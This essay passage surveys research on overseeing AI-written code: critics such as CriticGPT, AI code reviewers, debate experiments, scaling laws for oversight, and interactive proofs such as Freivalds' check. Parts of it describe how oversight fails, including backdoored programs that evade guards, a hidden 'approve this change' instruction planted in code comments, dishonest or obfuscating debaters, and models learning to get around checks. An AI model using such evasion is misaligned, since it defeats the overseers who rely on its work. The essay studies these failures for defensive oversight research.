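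Splitting a program into small pieces also leaves the total amount of reading unchanged, and it adds connections to check. A program of 100,000 lines, split into pieces of 100 lines, has 1,000 pieces and almost half a million pairs of pieces that might conflict. In most pairs, the two pieces will be unrelated, but the overseer needs some way to find the pairs that are related.

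## Can other AI systems do the reading for the overseer?

The overseer of a 100,000-line program cannot compare half a million pairs of pieces, but an AI system might find the few pairs that conflict. It could report that one part of the bill-splitting program counts in cents while another prints the result as dollars. An AI system that looks for faults in another system's work and reports them to a judge is called a critic. The overseer still has to decide whether the critic is right, but that is often easier than finding the fault herself. If the critic also suggests splitting $100 among three people and looking at the bill, she can find out by running the program, without reading any code.

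A critic can also miss faults, or report faults that don't exist.

### A critic for ChatGPT's code

In 2024, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to comment on code that ChatGPT had written. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes the training. OpenAI paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs, explain each bug, and check that an existing critic missed it at least once in three attempts. The programmers then rated several critiques of the altered program, and CriticGPT learned to write critiques that people rated highly.

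McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with reviewers drawn from the contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and typically spent about fifty minutes on each program. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT, which had no special training as a critic, caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did.

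Other contractors compared the critiques without knowing who had written them. They preferred CriticGPT's critique to the human one more than 80% of the time for inserted bugs and 63% of the time for mistakes ChatGPT had made itself. CriticGPT had an advantage on the inserted bugs because it had trained on similar ones, while people had an advantage on ChatGPT's own mistakes because the researchers only used mistakes that a person had already noticed.

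McAleese and colleagues think the human reviewers did worse mainly because they made fewer comments. Some reviewers also didn't know the software libraries a program used, and some bugs were hard to spot.

CriticGPT reviewed a program that was supposed to open files only if they were in a folder called "/safedir". The program checked only whether a file's location began with "/safedir". CriticGPT pointed out that files in folders with similar names would also pass this check. For example, the program would open any file in "/safedir-old". An overseer who could not read the program could confirm the problem by telling the program to open a file in such a folder. In the same review, CriticGPT exaggerated several lesser problems.

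Critics that make more claims catch more bugs, but they also raise more false alarms. CriticGPT invented bugs and complained about trivial matters much more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT. When reviewers started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and raised fewer false alarms, though still more than reviewers working without it. Contractors preferred these joint critiques to those of unassisted reviewers 60% of the time. The assisted reviewers contributed mostly by deleting bad comments and seldom added a problem that CriticGPT had missed.

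False alarms can mislead people as well as waste their time. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that people sometimes rated an answer wrongly after reading CriticGPT's description of a problem that did not exist.

These comparisons do not give a false acceptance rate, because the reviewers wrote critiques instead of accepting or rejecting programs. In another test, contractors saw two solutions to a hard contest problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to say which was correct without running either. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not help them significantly. The researchers had to sample many solutions to find problems this hard that ChatGPT could sometimes solve, and one quick critique usually couldn't find the bug in the failing solution. An overseer might face the same difficulty if an AI system used far more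 computation to write a program than the critic used to check it.

McAleese and colleagues also ran a critic on answers, most of them not code, that a first rater had called "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second rater read both the answer and the critique, and in 24% of these cases rated the answer substantially lower. Second raters who saw "flawless" answers without a critique did so only 6% of the time. The difference overstates how much a critique helps someone judge a given answer, because the critic also chose which answers the second raters would recheck. But that selection is itself useful to an overseer who has time to check only a few programs.

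### How many false alarms are too many?

CriticGPT read short pieces of code and could not run them. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a later OpenAI reviewer that can open the rest of a software project and run its code. With these abilities, a model caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. *Steerability via constraints* (Winninger, 2026) reports a preliminary experiment in which a small model found 10 of 11 planted faults instead of 6 when the code followed strict rules and the model had a tool for looking up documentation.

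Trębacz and colleagues deliberately let their reviewer miss some bugs so that it would raise fewer false alarms, because engineers stop using a tool that keeps bothering them. They judge a comment by its expected value:

*P*(right) × time saved − time to check it − *P*(wrong) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a real bug would take up 60 minutes of an engineer's time later, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 5 minutes in lost concentration. A comment with a 50% chance of being right saves 30 − 10 − 2.5 = 17.5 minutes on average. One with a 10% chance saves 6 − 10 − 4.5 = −8.5 minutes, which is a net loss, so the reviewer should not post it.

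The answer changes if the overseer cannot read code. If she needs an hour to check a comment about how the program works internally, even the first comment takes more time than it saves. But if the comment tells her what to type and what will go wrong, she may be able to check it in a minute. When the reviewer doesn't report a bug, she is also worse off than the engineer, who might still notice it. A reviewer designed for engineers may therefore hold back warnings she needs and phrase the others in a way she can't use.

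By October 2025, this reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside OpenAI. It commented on 36% of the changes that OpenAI's coding agent had written entirely by itself. Of those comments, 46% led to a change in the code, compared with 53% of its comments on changes written by people. These percentages suggest that many comments are useful, but they don't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may start to treat a review without comments as a guarantee.

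### Two strong models and a weaker judge

A critic that objects to every program will flag all the faulty ones, so a fair test must also include correct programs and let the critic approve them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports such a test on 976 programming contest problems and 120 logic puzzles. In the puzzles, a model is given examples of how one colored grid becomes another, and has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

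For each problem, a strong model called the proposer wrote an answer. In debate, a second copy of that model, the critic, said whether it agreed, and both then argued for two rounds. A weaker model, the judge, read the problem, the answer and the arguments, and decided whether the answer was correct. In consultancy, there was no critic, and the judge read only the proposer's arguments for its answer. The proposer always defended its own answer and the critic was free to agree with it, whereas earlier experiments often made a model defend an answer it would not have given.

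Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with a measure called macro-F1, which prevents a judge from doing well by approving everything. It starts with a separate score for each verdict:

F1 = 2*h* / (*g* + *m*)

For the verdict "incorrect", *g* is the number of answers the judge called incorrect, *m* is the number that really were incorrect, and *h* is the number that were both. Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the matching score for "correct".

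If 20 of 100 programs are wrong, the reviewer who accepts 90% of right programs and half of wrong ones rejects 18 programs, 10 of which are wrong. Her F1 for "incorrect" is therefore 20 / (18 + 20), or 0.53. The table compares her with two other reviewers of the same programs.

| Reviewer | Right verdicts | F1 for "correct" | F1 for "incorrect" | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80% | 0.89 | 0 | 0.44 |
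| Accepts 90% of right, 50% of wrong | 82% | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Accepts 90% of right, 10% of wrong | 90% | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

The first two reviewers are only two points apart in accuracy but 27 points (hundredths) apart in macro-F1.

Elasky and colleagues tried five pairs of models. The number before "B" in an open model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

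| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Problems the proposer solved | Problems the judge could solve | Macro-F1, debate compared with consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% | 65% | +14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 13% | +14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 29% | +15.7 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% | 59% | +1.4 points (not significant) |
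| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% | 52% | −0.2 points (not significant) |

With simpler instructions to the judge, the gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the more dependable figure. Debate therefore helped three of the five judges, by about 7 to 16 points.

Most of the improvement came from judging wrong answers better. Elasky and colleagues report that, for the three judges that benefited, debate reduced the share of wrong answers they accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points without making them reject many more correct ones. But macro-F1 can also rise for other reasons. Claude Opus 4.5 tended to reject correct answers to puzzles it could not solve. When it saw the critic's opinion as well as the answer, its acceptance rate rose by 33 percentage points for correct answers, but also by about 8 points for wrong ones.

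### When did the critic help?

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the other two, it was about as good as the judge, so it could do little to help.

The judges also differed in how they treated critics. Elasky and colleagues examined transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict, and recorded whether it had worked anything out for itself. The successful judges usually had, with or without a critic. For example, a judge might trace a program on an input that the critic said would break it. gpt-oss-20B checked 67–82% of the time without a critic, but only 16–31% of the time with one. With a critic, it usually just summarized what the two sides had said. Qwen3-4B also checked less with a critic.

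This resembles what happened at NASA, where developers who expected later tests to catch their mistakes read code carelessly. But both weak critics had judges that stopped checking, so the experiment cannot show whether the weak critics or the lack of checking matters more. Five pairs are also too few to establish a general rule. Both puzzle pairs succeeded, while two of the three code pairs failed.

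In every pair, the strong model checked answers better than it produced them. It solved 60–74% of the problems by itself but judged 76–91% of answers correctly. A model that approved every answer would be right only as often as the proposer was, so this is evidence of real checking. But the gap was also large in the two pairs where debate failed. As in the dispute between Christiano and Wentworth, it is not enough for checking to be easier than producing for the same model. The critic must know something the judge does not, and the judge must be able to use it.

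### More rounds and more questions

The judges did just as well when they saw only the answer and the critic's first statement as when they saw the full debate. For the three successful pairs, they reached the same verdict both ways in 94–99% of cases. The next table gives macro-F1 for the largest code experiment, in which Qwen3.5-122B wrote and criticized the programs.

| What the judge saw | Smaller judge (35B) | Smaller judge, simpler instructions | Judge as large as the proposer (122B) |
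|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 0.661 | 0.746 | 0.801 |
| The answer and its author's defense | 0.692 | 0.774 | 0.805 |
| The answer and one critique | 0.846 | 0.847 | 0.847 |
| A full debate | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.837 |

One critique brought the smaller judge up to the level of the larger one. This is encouraging for weak overseers, but the scores rose no further. In all three successful pairs, the judge scored within three points of the critic. The judge had in effect adopted the critic's opinion, and would have done about as well by copying it.

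A judge is still useful if the critic might be lying, because the judge can catch claims that fail a check. Elasky and colleagues did not test this, because their critics gave their own opinions and nobody had rewarded them for misleading the judge.

Telling the smaller judge to be skeptical made some of its verdicts worse. Its original instructions were to distrust the proposer's defense and work through an example before deciding. In some debates where both sides correctly said a program was right, the judge made up a counterexample, got the arithmetic wrong and rejected the program. Removing these instructions improved its verdicts when it heard only from the proposer. An overseer who does not understand a program could make the same mistake if someone merely told her to be more critical.

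Elasky and colleagues let the judge ask questions between rounds in preliminary tests with Qwen3.5-122B, and found no significant effect on accuracy. Together with the result on extra rounds, this counts against the idea that more conversation is better in itself. If the critic can name an input that breaks the program, the judge has what it needs after one message, but if the critic has not found the fault, the judge may not know what to ask.

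But all these judges were models, the test of asking questions was preliminary, and the programs were short enough for the judge to see in full. A person might need to ask what a term means before she can use a critique, and a larger program might require many questions to find the relevant part. Questions can also help an overseer work out what she wants, but in these problems the goal was already fixed. Proofs about debate suggest that long exchanges can achieve more, but they assume a far more structured exchange.

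### Do people judge debates better than models do?

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) tested people as well as AI models. It collected 507 human judgments about scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic airliners. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Participants chose which of two statements was true. In the basic version, they then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the statements, in three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again.

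After reading a debate, people were right 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3% before. In consultancy, one model answered a judge's questions while defending a statement that was true in half the sessions and false in the rest. Accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

The improvement with debate is statistically significant, but a group that starts at 41% would rise to about 50% if its members forgot what they believed and guessed. Of the 92 people, 38 were right before the debate and 53 were right after it. In a group that small, 53 correct answers are not clearly better than guessing. The gap between the final scores of the debate and consultancy groups is also not large enough to rule out chance. Consultancy was a weak comparison too, since half the time it gave people only arguments for a false statement.

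People's confidence was somewhat informative after a debate. Those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone in the combined sample. Combining several people's answers also helped. When Carro and colleagues counted the votes of small groups, the majority was right 62.5% of the time after a debate and 43.1% before. Letting people discuss the debate with each other brought no further improvement.

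Results for model judges were mixed. Among models not told to hold a particular belief, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though this might have been chance, and a small open model, Gemma 3 4B, fell from 72% to 48%. The comparison with people is uneven because most of these models started with much more knowledge of the subjects. They had less to gain from a debate, and a persuasive argument for the false statement could lead them to abandon a right answer.

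The paper's title therefore oversimplifies the results a little, but they do show that researchers should not assume people will respond to a debate as models do. They don't show what people would do with a debate about code, where an overseer can often test a claim by running the program. She couldn't test a claim about the history of aviation that way. An experiment closer to her situation would give non-programmers a mixture of correct and faulty programs, with and without an AI critic, let them run the code, and count how many faulty programs they accepted.

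### What happens as the gap grows?

The judges in Elasky and colleagues' experiment were only somewhat weaker than the proposers. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how oversight would fare as the gap widened. They had models play games in which a guard tries to stop an opponent, and rated the players with Elo scores, which come from chess. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about ten games out of eleven.

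In one game, the opponent hides a deliberate fault, called a backdoor, in a contest program. The opponent wins if the program still passes its original tests, gives a wrong output on an input the opponent has chosen, and does not make the guard suspicious. In another game, the guard judges a debate about general knowledge.

Engels and colleagues also gave each model a general Elo score, based on how often people preferred its answers to those of other models. They fitted lines relating this score to skill in each game. When the opponent's general score is 400 points higher than the overseer's, these lines imply that oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time in the debate game and 10.0% of the time in the backdoor game. The success rate falls further as the opponent gets stronger.

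These estimates allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees one stronger still. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. If each of three steps works 80% of the time, all three work 51% of the time.

The 10% figure depends heavily on the fitted lines. In the games the models played, even the strongest opponents did not clearly win more than half the time against the weakest guards. Stronger opponents won more often because their backdoors were more likely to work, not because the working ones were harder to notice. That advantage must stop growing once nearly every backdoor works, so the lines may underestimate how often oversight succeeds against much stronger models. They could also overestimate it, because the backdoors were simpler than real attacks and often obvious to people. It is more credible that oversight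 that works across a small gap may fail across a large one, at a rate that depends on the task, than that the 10% figure is accurate.

### Should AI review replace human review?

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that people should stop reviewing most code changes. AI agents write more code than people can read, so mandatory human review either delays everything or becomes a formality, in which reviewers approve code because it looks plausible and passes the tests. In his view, this gives a false sense of safety, while an independent agent could read the whole project, run the tests and fix the problems it found.

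The experiments on experienced reviewers support the first part of this argument, that people review badly, but they don't show that agents review well enough. Monperrus presents no new experiment, and much of his evidence concerns agents' success at repairing real software, as measured by tests. Wu and colleagues found that an agent can pass tests and still leave a program insecure. Comparing human and AI reviewers would require knowing how often each accepts faulty programs and rejects correct ones.

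Monperrus also makes large exceptions. He would keep people in charge of high-risk changes, new designs, code for which the law requires a responsible person, and code whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has received. The last exception may be very large, because people often discover what they want only when they see a program that does something else. He also acknowledges the danger that someone could hide an instruction such as "approve this change" in a program's comments, where the reviewing agent would read it.

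*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) gives an extreme example of what AI reviewers can miss. The researchers studied changes to instruction files, which tell coding agents in ordinary language how to work on a project, such as which commands to run or which folders to leave alone. No compiler or test can check whether this advice is true or necessary, so reviewers have to judge for themselves.

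Yang and colleagues collected 1,912 concerns about 446 changes and confirmed that the concerns were well founded. They then asked three AI coding tools to review the same changes, with access to each project. Each tool raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of the concerns, and the three together raised 6.9%. The tools seldom noticed that something was missing or that a rule should not exist. None caught any of the 38 references to things that had never existed in the project.

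These percentages do not apply to code. Yang and colleagues cite studies in which single AI tools raised 20–32% of the expected concerns about code in one collection, and the best tool scored 73–77% in another. Their own scoring was also strict, giving an AI reviewer credit only for raising the same concern as the person, not for finding a different real problem. The lowest-scoring tool often wrote just a sentence or two, so it may have missed some concerns because its reviews were so short, which better instructions might correct.

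The study is still relevant to code oversight because an instruction file resembles a specification. Both describe what someone wants, and a reader who compares either one only with the existing project may not notice what it leaves out. Handing all review to AI therefore seems riskiest where the overseer's own knowledge matters most. The accountant could let an agent look for crashes in her reconciliation script, but she should decide for herself whether it treats refunds correctly.

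### Do reviewer and author make the same mistakes?

A second reviewer is most useful when it notices faults the first one missed. Suppose an AI system writes 20 faulty programs, and each of two AI reviewers accepts 20% of faulty programs. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept 4% of the programs, or about one. If they always make the same mistakes, both will accept the same four, and the second reviewer adds nothing. The pairs of human readers in the later NASA project were useful because they mostly found different faults.

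*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measures how much models' mistakes overlap, correcting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. On yes-or-no questions, two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree 82% of the time even if their mistakes are unrelated. By the paper's measure, more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes, and AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them.

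This is a problem for an overseer who plans to rely on better models as her own ability to check code falls behind. Each new reviewer may miss fewer faults than the last, but a larger share of the faults it misses may also be missed by the model that wrote the code. Choosing a reviewer from another company, one of the remedies Monperrus suggests, may help less than the overseer expects.

In a small example from Yang and colleagues, two tools built on models from different companies both recommended that a project replace Java 21 with Java 25, describing Java 25 as the latest version with long-term support. The person responsible for the file had confirmed that Java 21 was correct. Yang and colleagues say the tools made up the claim about Java 25, but Java 25 did become a long-term version in September 2025, so the models may have applied newer facts to an older change. If so, both made the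 same mistake for the same reason, and their agreement was not independent evidence.

Review can still be useful when the same model is both author and reviewer. Elasky and colleagues used one model as both proposer and critic, and the critic still identified many of the proposer's wrong answers. A model may be better at finding faults in a program than at writing one. Special training can also change what a model detects. McAleese and colleagues trained separate models only to classify whether someone had tampered with a program. In the tenth of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time.

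Trębacz and colleagues also use the same underlying model to write code and to review it. When they tested the reviewer on problems that people had already confirmed, it found a smaller share of them in AI-written code than in human-written code. This could be because the model misses the same faults when reviewing as when writing, or because AI and people leave different kinds of bugs. The test also leaves out faults that nobody has found, including any that both the model and its human users overlook.

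Training a coding model to win an AI reviewer's approval could increase the overlap, for the same reason that training on human approval can favor the faults people miss. Trębacz and colleagues advise against using the same reviewer to train a model and to check its finished work. They also watch for signs that the model has learned to get around the checks.

An overseer can measure some of this without reading code. She can have someone plant known faults in a sample of programs, mix these with programs that experts have checked, and count how many of each kind the AI reviewer accepts. That would give her both *f* and *a*. But the estimate will be too optimistic if the author's real faults are harder for the reviewer to see than the planted ones.

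## When does repeated questioning give a guarantee?

Letting the judge ask questions made no significant difference in Elasky and colleagues' preliminary tests. But some kinds of questioning work even when the person answering knows far more than the questioner and may be lying.

You can sometimes test a skill that you don't have yourself. Suppose a friend says she can taste the difference between two brands of cola, and you can't. You toss a coin to choose a brand, pour a glass where she can't see, and ask her which it is. If she is bluffing, she has a 50% chance of being right each time, and a 1/32 chance, or about 3%, of being right five times in a row.

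Computer scientists call this kind of exchange an interactive proof. A powerful prover, who may be dishonest, makes a claim. A weaker verifier asks questions, then accepts or rejects it. The exchange must have the two properties that Kirchner and colleagues aimed for when they trained a model to write checkable solutions. Completeness means that the verifier will very probably accept a true claim if the prover is honest. Soundness means that the verifier will very probably reject a false claim, whatever the prover does.

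Kirchner and colleagues could only estimate soundness by attacking their verifier. In an interactive proof, you can prove a limit on how often the verifier accepts a false claim, because each question has a known chance of exposing one and the prover can't predict the question. The test with your friend likewise depends on her not seeing the bottle.

### Checking a multiplication with random numbers

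Rūsiņš Freivalds published one of the simplest checks of this kind in 1977. It tests whether two matrices, which are grids of numbers, were multiplied correctly. To get the number in the first row and second column of the product, you multiply the first row of one matrix by the second column of the other, number by number, and add up the results.

Let *A* have rows (2, 3) and (1, 4), and *B* have rows (1, 2) and (3, 1). The correct product has rows (11, 7) and (13, 6). Suppose an AI system gives a product *C* with rows (11, 7) and (13, 5), so the last number is wrong. The overseer tosses a coin for each column of *C* to get a random column *t* of zeros and ones. She multiplies *B* by *t*, multiplies *A* by the result, and compares this with *C* times *t*. If *C* were right, the two would always be equal.

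| Random column *t* | *B* times *t* | *A* times that | *C* times *t* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Pass |
| 1, 0 | 1, 3 | 11, 13 | 11, 13 | Pass |
| 0, 1 | 2, 1 | 7, 6 | 7, 5 | Fail |
| 1, 1 | 3, 4 | 18, 19 | 18, 18 | Fail |

The wrong product passes for two of the four columns, and no wrong product of any size can pass more than half the time. Suppose *C* is wrong by an amount *d* in some row and column *k*, and the overseer has tossed every coin except the one for column *k*. In that row, the two results differ by some fixed amount if the last coin gives 0, and by that amount plus or minus *d* if it gives 1. These differences cannot both be zero, so at least one outcome of the last toss reveals the error. A wrong product therefore passes one check with probability at most 1/2, and five checks with probability at most 1/32.

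For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the usual way of multiplying takes about two billion additions and multiplications, while five rounds of Freivalds' check take about 30 million. If one of the million entries in *C* is wrong, an overseer who recalculates an entry at random has a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. A single round of Freivalds' check has at least a one-in-two chance of detecting the error, because each number it compares depends on a whole row of *C*.

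The AI system must hand over *C* before the overseer tosses the coins. If it had access to *t* beforehand, and *t* was 1, 0, it could put all its errors in the second column and pass.

### Programs that check their output

The computer scientist Manuel Blum proposed building such checks into software. Blum and Kannan developed the idea, which they called program checkers, in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (1995). A checker examines the output a program gives for one input. It always approves if the program is correct, and very probably reports an error if that output is wrong.

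A program that sorts a list of numbers should turn 30, 10, 20 into 10, 20, 30. A checker can easily confirm that each number is at least as large as the one before, but UC Davis' *Lecture 11* points out that a program that returned 10, 20, 20 would pass this check. The checker must also confirm that the output has the same items as the input.

The checker can compare the items in the input and output lists using a random number *x*. For each list, it subtracts every item from *x* and multiplies the results. With *x* = 50, the input 30, 10, 20 gives 20 × 40 × 30 = 24,000, and the faulty output 10, 20, 20 gives 40 × 30 × 30 = 36,000, so the lists differ. If the lists contain the same items, the two products are equal for every *x*. If they don't, the products are equal for fewer values of *x* than there are items in the list. For a list of 1,000 items and an *x* drawn at random from a million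 possible values, the checker misses the error less than 0.1% of the time.

The program can also make checking easier by supplying extra output called a certificate. In this case, the certificate lists each output number's position in the input. For 10, 20, 30 it is 2, 3, 1. The checker confirms that each position holds the right number and that no position appears twice. A program that returned 10, 20, 20 would have to use position 3 twice or give a position that holds a different number. This check involves no chance. The article *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* gives a checker for these certificates that is only 14 lines long, and its authors proved the checker correct.

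When a checker approves one output, the overseer learns nothing about whether the next will be correct. UC Davis' *Lecture 10* distinguishes between a program that is "buggy" on a particular input and one that is buggy on at least one input. A checker detects only bugs that affect the input it is checking. If a sorting program fails on one list in a million, 10,000 random tests will probably miss the fault. The checker will also miss it until the program receives that list, but will then very probably catch it. For this reason, Wasserman and Blum argue in *Software reliability via run-time result-checking* that working software should include checkers.

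Whether catching the fault at that moment is good enough depends on what the program does. An online shop can run a slower sorting program instead, but a program that steers an aircraft may have no time for a second attempt.

### Allowing for human mistakes

The guarantees described so far assume that the verifier carries out every check correctly, which people don't always do. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, worked out what remains of the guarantee when a person does the checking.

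Their reviewer keeps a score that starts at 1. Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check done correctly, and let *c* be the lowest chance that she does the check correctly. A false claim can pass because she slips or because the check misses the fault, so its chance of passing is at most

*b* = (1 − *c*) + *cq*

Each passed check multiplies the score by 1/*b*. The reviewer rejects the claim as soon as one check fails. To accept at most 5% of false claims, she accepts a claim once its score reaches 1/0.05 = 20, and rejects it if she runs out of time first.

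This works because a false claim can't raise the score on average. It passes with probability at most *b*. Passing multiplies the score by 1/*b*, and failing sets it to zero. The average therefore never rises above 1, so the score can reach 20 at most one time in 20. This limit holds even if the AI system adapts its answers to everything the reviewer has asked.

The next table applies the formula to Freivalds' check, with *q* = 0.5 and a reviewer who does each check correctly 95% of the time. It assumes that every mistake in checking a true claim makes the claim fail.

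| Checks | Score if all pass | False claims that pass them all (at most) | True claims that pass them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 53% | 95% |
| 3 | 6.9 | 14% | 86% |
| 5 | 25 | 4% | 77% |
| 10 | 629 | 0.2% | 60% |

She can accept a claim after five checks, but by then she has rejected nearly a quarter of the true claims. More checks would protect her better against false claims, but she would also reject more true ones.

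The 5% limit applies to one review of one claim, so it doesn't cover giving a rejected claim another chance. If an AI system submits ten faulty answers and she reviews each afresh, the chance that she accepts at least one could be as high as 40%. Coding agents often revise their work and resubmit it until someone approves.

### When small checks beat one large one

Zhang and colleagues also asked when a person should make several small checks instead of one large one. They compared two ways of reviewing the product of two 20-by-20 matrices. The reviewer could multiply the matrices herself or spend the same total effort on five of Freivalds' checks. She wanted to accept at most 5% of wrong products and at least 90% of right ones.

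| Method | Wrong products accepted (at most) | Right products accepted (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply everything once | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five random checks | 3.3% | 91.1% |

Multiplying everything would be a perfect check if she never made mistakes, but Zhang and colleagues assumed that she would make one about 6% of the time on such a long task. The small checks met both targets, but this large check missed the first. With four small checks, she might have accepted too many wrong products, and with six she might have rejected too many right ones.

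Small checks have two disadvantages, which are that each gets only part of the reviewer's effort and that a true claim has to pass all of them. In this example, the reviewer had to be about 99% reliable on each small check, compared with 95% for the large one. Small checks are therefore better only if they are easy enough that she makes far fewer mistakes on them. When Zhang and colleagues halved the assumed mental load of the large check, it met both targets too. Greater expertise can have the same effect, so an expert may have less reason than a novice to split up a review.

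These reliability figures are assumptions, and nobody has tested the method on people. The figures would be difficult to measure because the reviewer must be at least as reliable as the formula assumes even when a dishonest AI system gives accurate answers in a form designed to confuse her, and an average success rate wouldn't show whether she is.

### When random checks find too little

Zhang and colleagues' main example is a conference schedule. An AI system claims that the schedule has no conflicts, and the organizer lists requirements, for example that a speaker named Lee can attend both of his sessions. She picks a requirement at random, asks the AI system for the relevant entries, and compares them with her own records.

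Suppose the list has 20 requirements, the schedule violates one of them, and the organizer makes no mistakes when checking. If she picks requirements at random, each check has a 5% chance of finding the violation. By the same arithmetic as for random tests, she needs 59 checks for a 95% chance of finding it. If she goes down the list instead, she is certain to find it within 20 checks.

The number 59 depends on the share of requirements that fail, not on the length of the list. If the schedule violated 5% of 20 million requirements, 59 random checks would still be enough. Random checks therefore work well when a claim is wrong in many places, but poorly when it is wrong in only one, unless something like Freivalds' multiplication makes that one error visible in many checks.

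Software failures often come from a single place in the code. If one line in 100,000 contains a security flaw, an overseer would have to read about 300,000 randomly chosen lines for a 95% chance of seeing a flawed one, and she would still have to recognize the flaw.

The same limit applies when the claim depends on human judgment. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) consider an AI system whose result depends on many such judgments, like whether each passage of a long legal contract is acceptable. They prove that a verifier can check the result with a few spot checks if a small share of wrong judgments would not change it. Other researchers had already shown that no method can do this efficiently in general when the result depends on every judgment. Chen and colleagues suggest making results less sensitive to wrong judgments by asking several people the same question and taking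 the majority answer. That can correct a careless judgment, but one ruinous clause still makes a contract bad even if all the others are fine.

### Why ordinary questions carry no guarantee

In a normal conversation, an overseer follows up on whatever looks odd instead of drawing questions at random. She may find a fault quickly this way, and one clear fault is enough to reject a program. But if she finds none, it is hard to judge how much that shows about the program.

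"Are you sure?" is the clearest case. An AI system can answer "yes" whether its program is right or wrong, so a wrong program may pass this question every time. In the formula, *q* is 1, so *b* is also 1, and each "yes" multiplies the score by 1, which leaves it unchanged however many times the question is asked.

Asking the AI system to explain a line is more useful but has a similar weakness. If one line in 500 is faulty, the system can explain the other 499 honestly. Nobody knows the chance that the overseer will ask about the faulty one, especially if earlier answers have steered her away from it. If she does ask, the explanation may sound as reasonable as the others.

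Zhang and colleagues therefore give such questions no weight in the score, although the answers may help the reviewer decide where to look next. She can mix them with random checks and still have a guarantee, but she will need more checks in total. For a schedule with 100 requirements and a reviewer who is 90% reliable, their formula requires 332 passed checks if every question is random and 1,663 if only a fifth are. A reviewer who makes a mistake one time in ten would almost certainly reject a correct schedule long before reaching 1,663 checks.

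Free questioning can still be informative on average. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned a stronger AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, about its answers to multiple-choice questions. The table shows how often Haiku accepted Sonnet's first answer without getting Sonnet to change it.

| Questions | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 67% | 15% |
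| Humanity's Last Exam (harder still) | 25% | 32% |

On the first set, Haiku's questions separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. On the second, they didn't separate them at all, and the small difference in the wrong direction could be due to chance. The models used the same method both times and had no way to tell from it how well it would work. An overseer who had measured her false acceptance rate on easy programs could wrongly assume that it would be the same on hard ones.

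### Letting a second AI system choose the questions

Another AI system might be able to point to a single fault that random questions and the overseer's own questions are unlikely to find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work for a large change to a program. One AI system writes the change, and a second says that a particular function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first defends the code by tracing the function step by step. The second disputes one step, which uses code from a shared library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company runs a different version. The human judge then only has to look up which version the company runs.

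Each reply narrows the dispute until it reaches something a person can check. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an explanation that a person could follow may be far too long to write out in full, even when the AI system's own reasoning is short. In theory, a debate needs to explore only one path through that explanation, but the second AI system has to know which step to dispute.

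Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes trials of this in which human debaters argued about physics questions, including one about icebergs, in front of human judges. Dishonest debaters found many ways to mislead, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, some debaters made vague statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. The remedy for AI debaters is to save a copy of the debater when it makes a statement. The opponent can then question the copy, which has no access to the later debate, and show the judge any contradiction.

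They found no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments with a false conclusion. Both debaters know that some step must be wrong, but neither can tell which.

They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A quick test can show that such a number has factors without finding them. Finding them is so hard that the security of a common form of encryption depends on it. A dishonest debater claims that the number has no factors, and supports this with two smaller claims:

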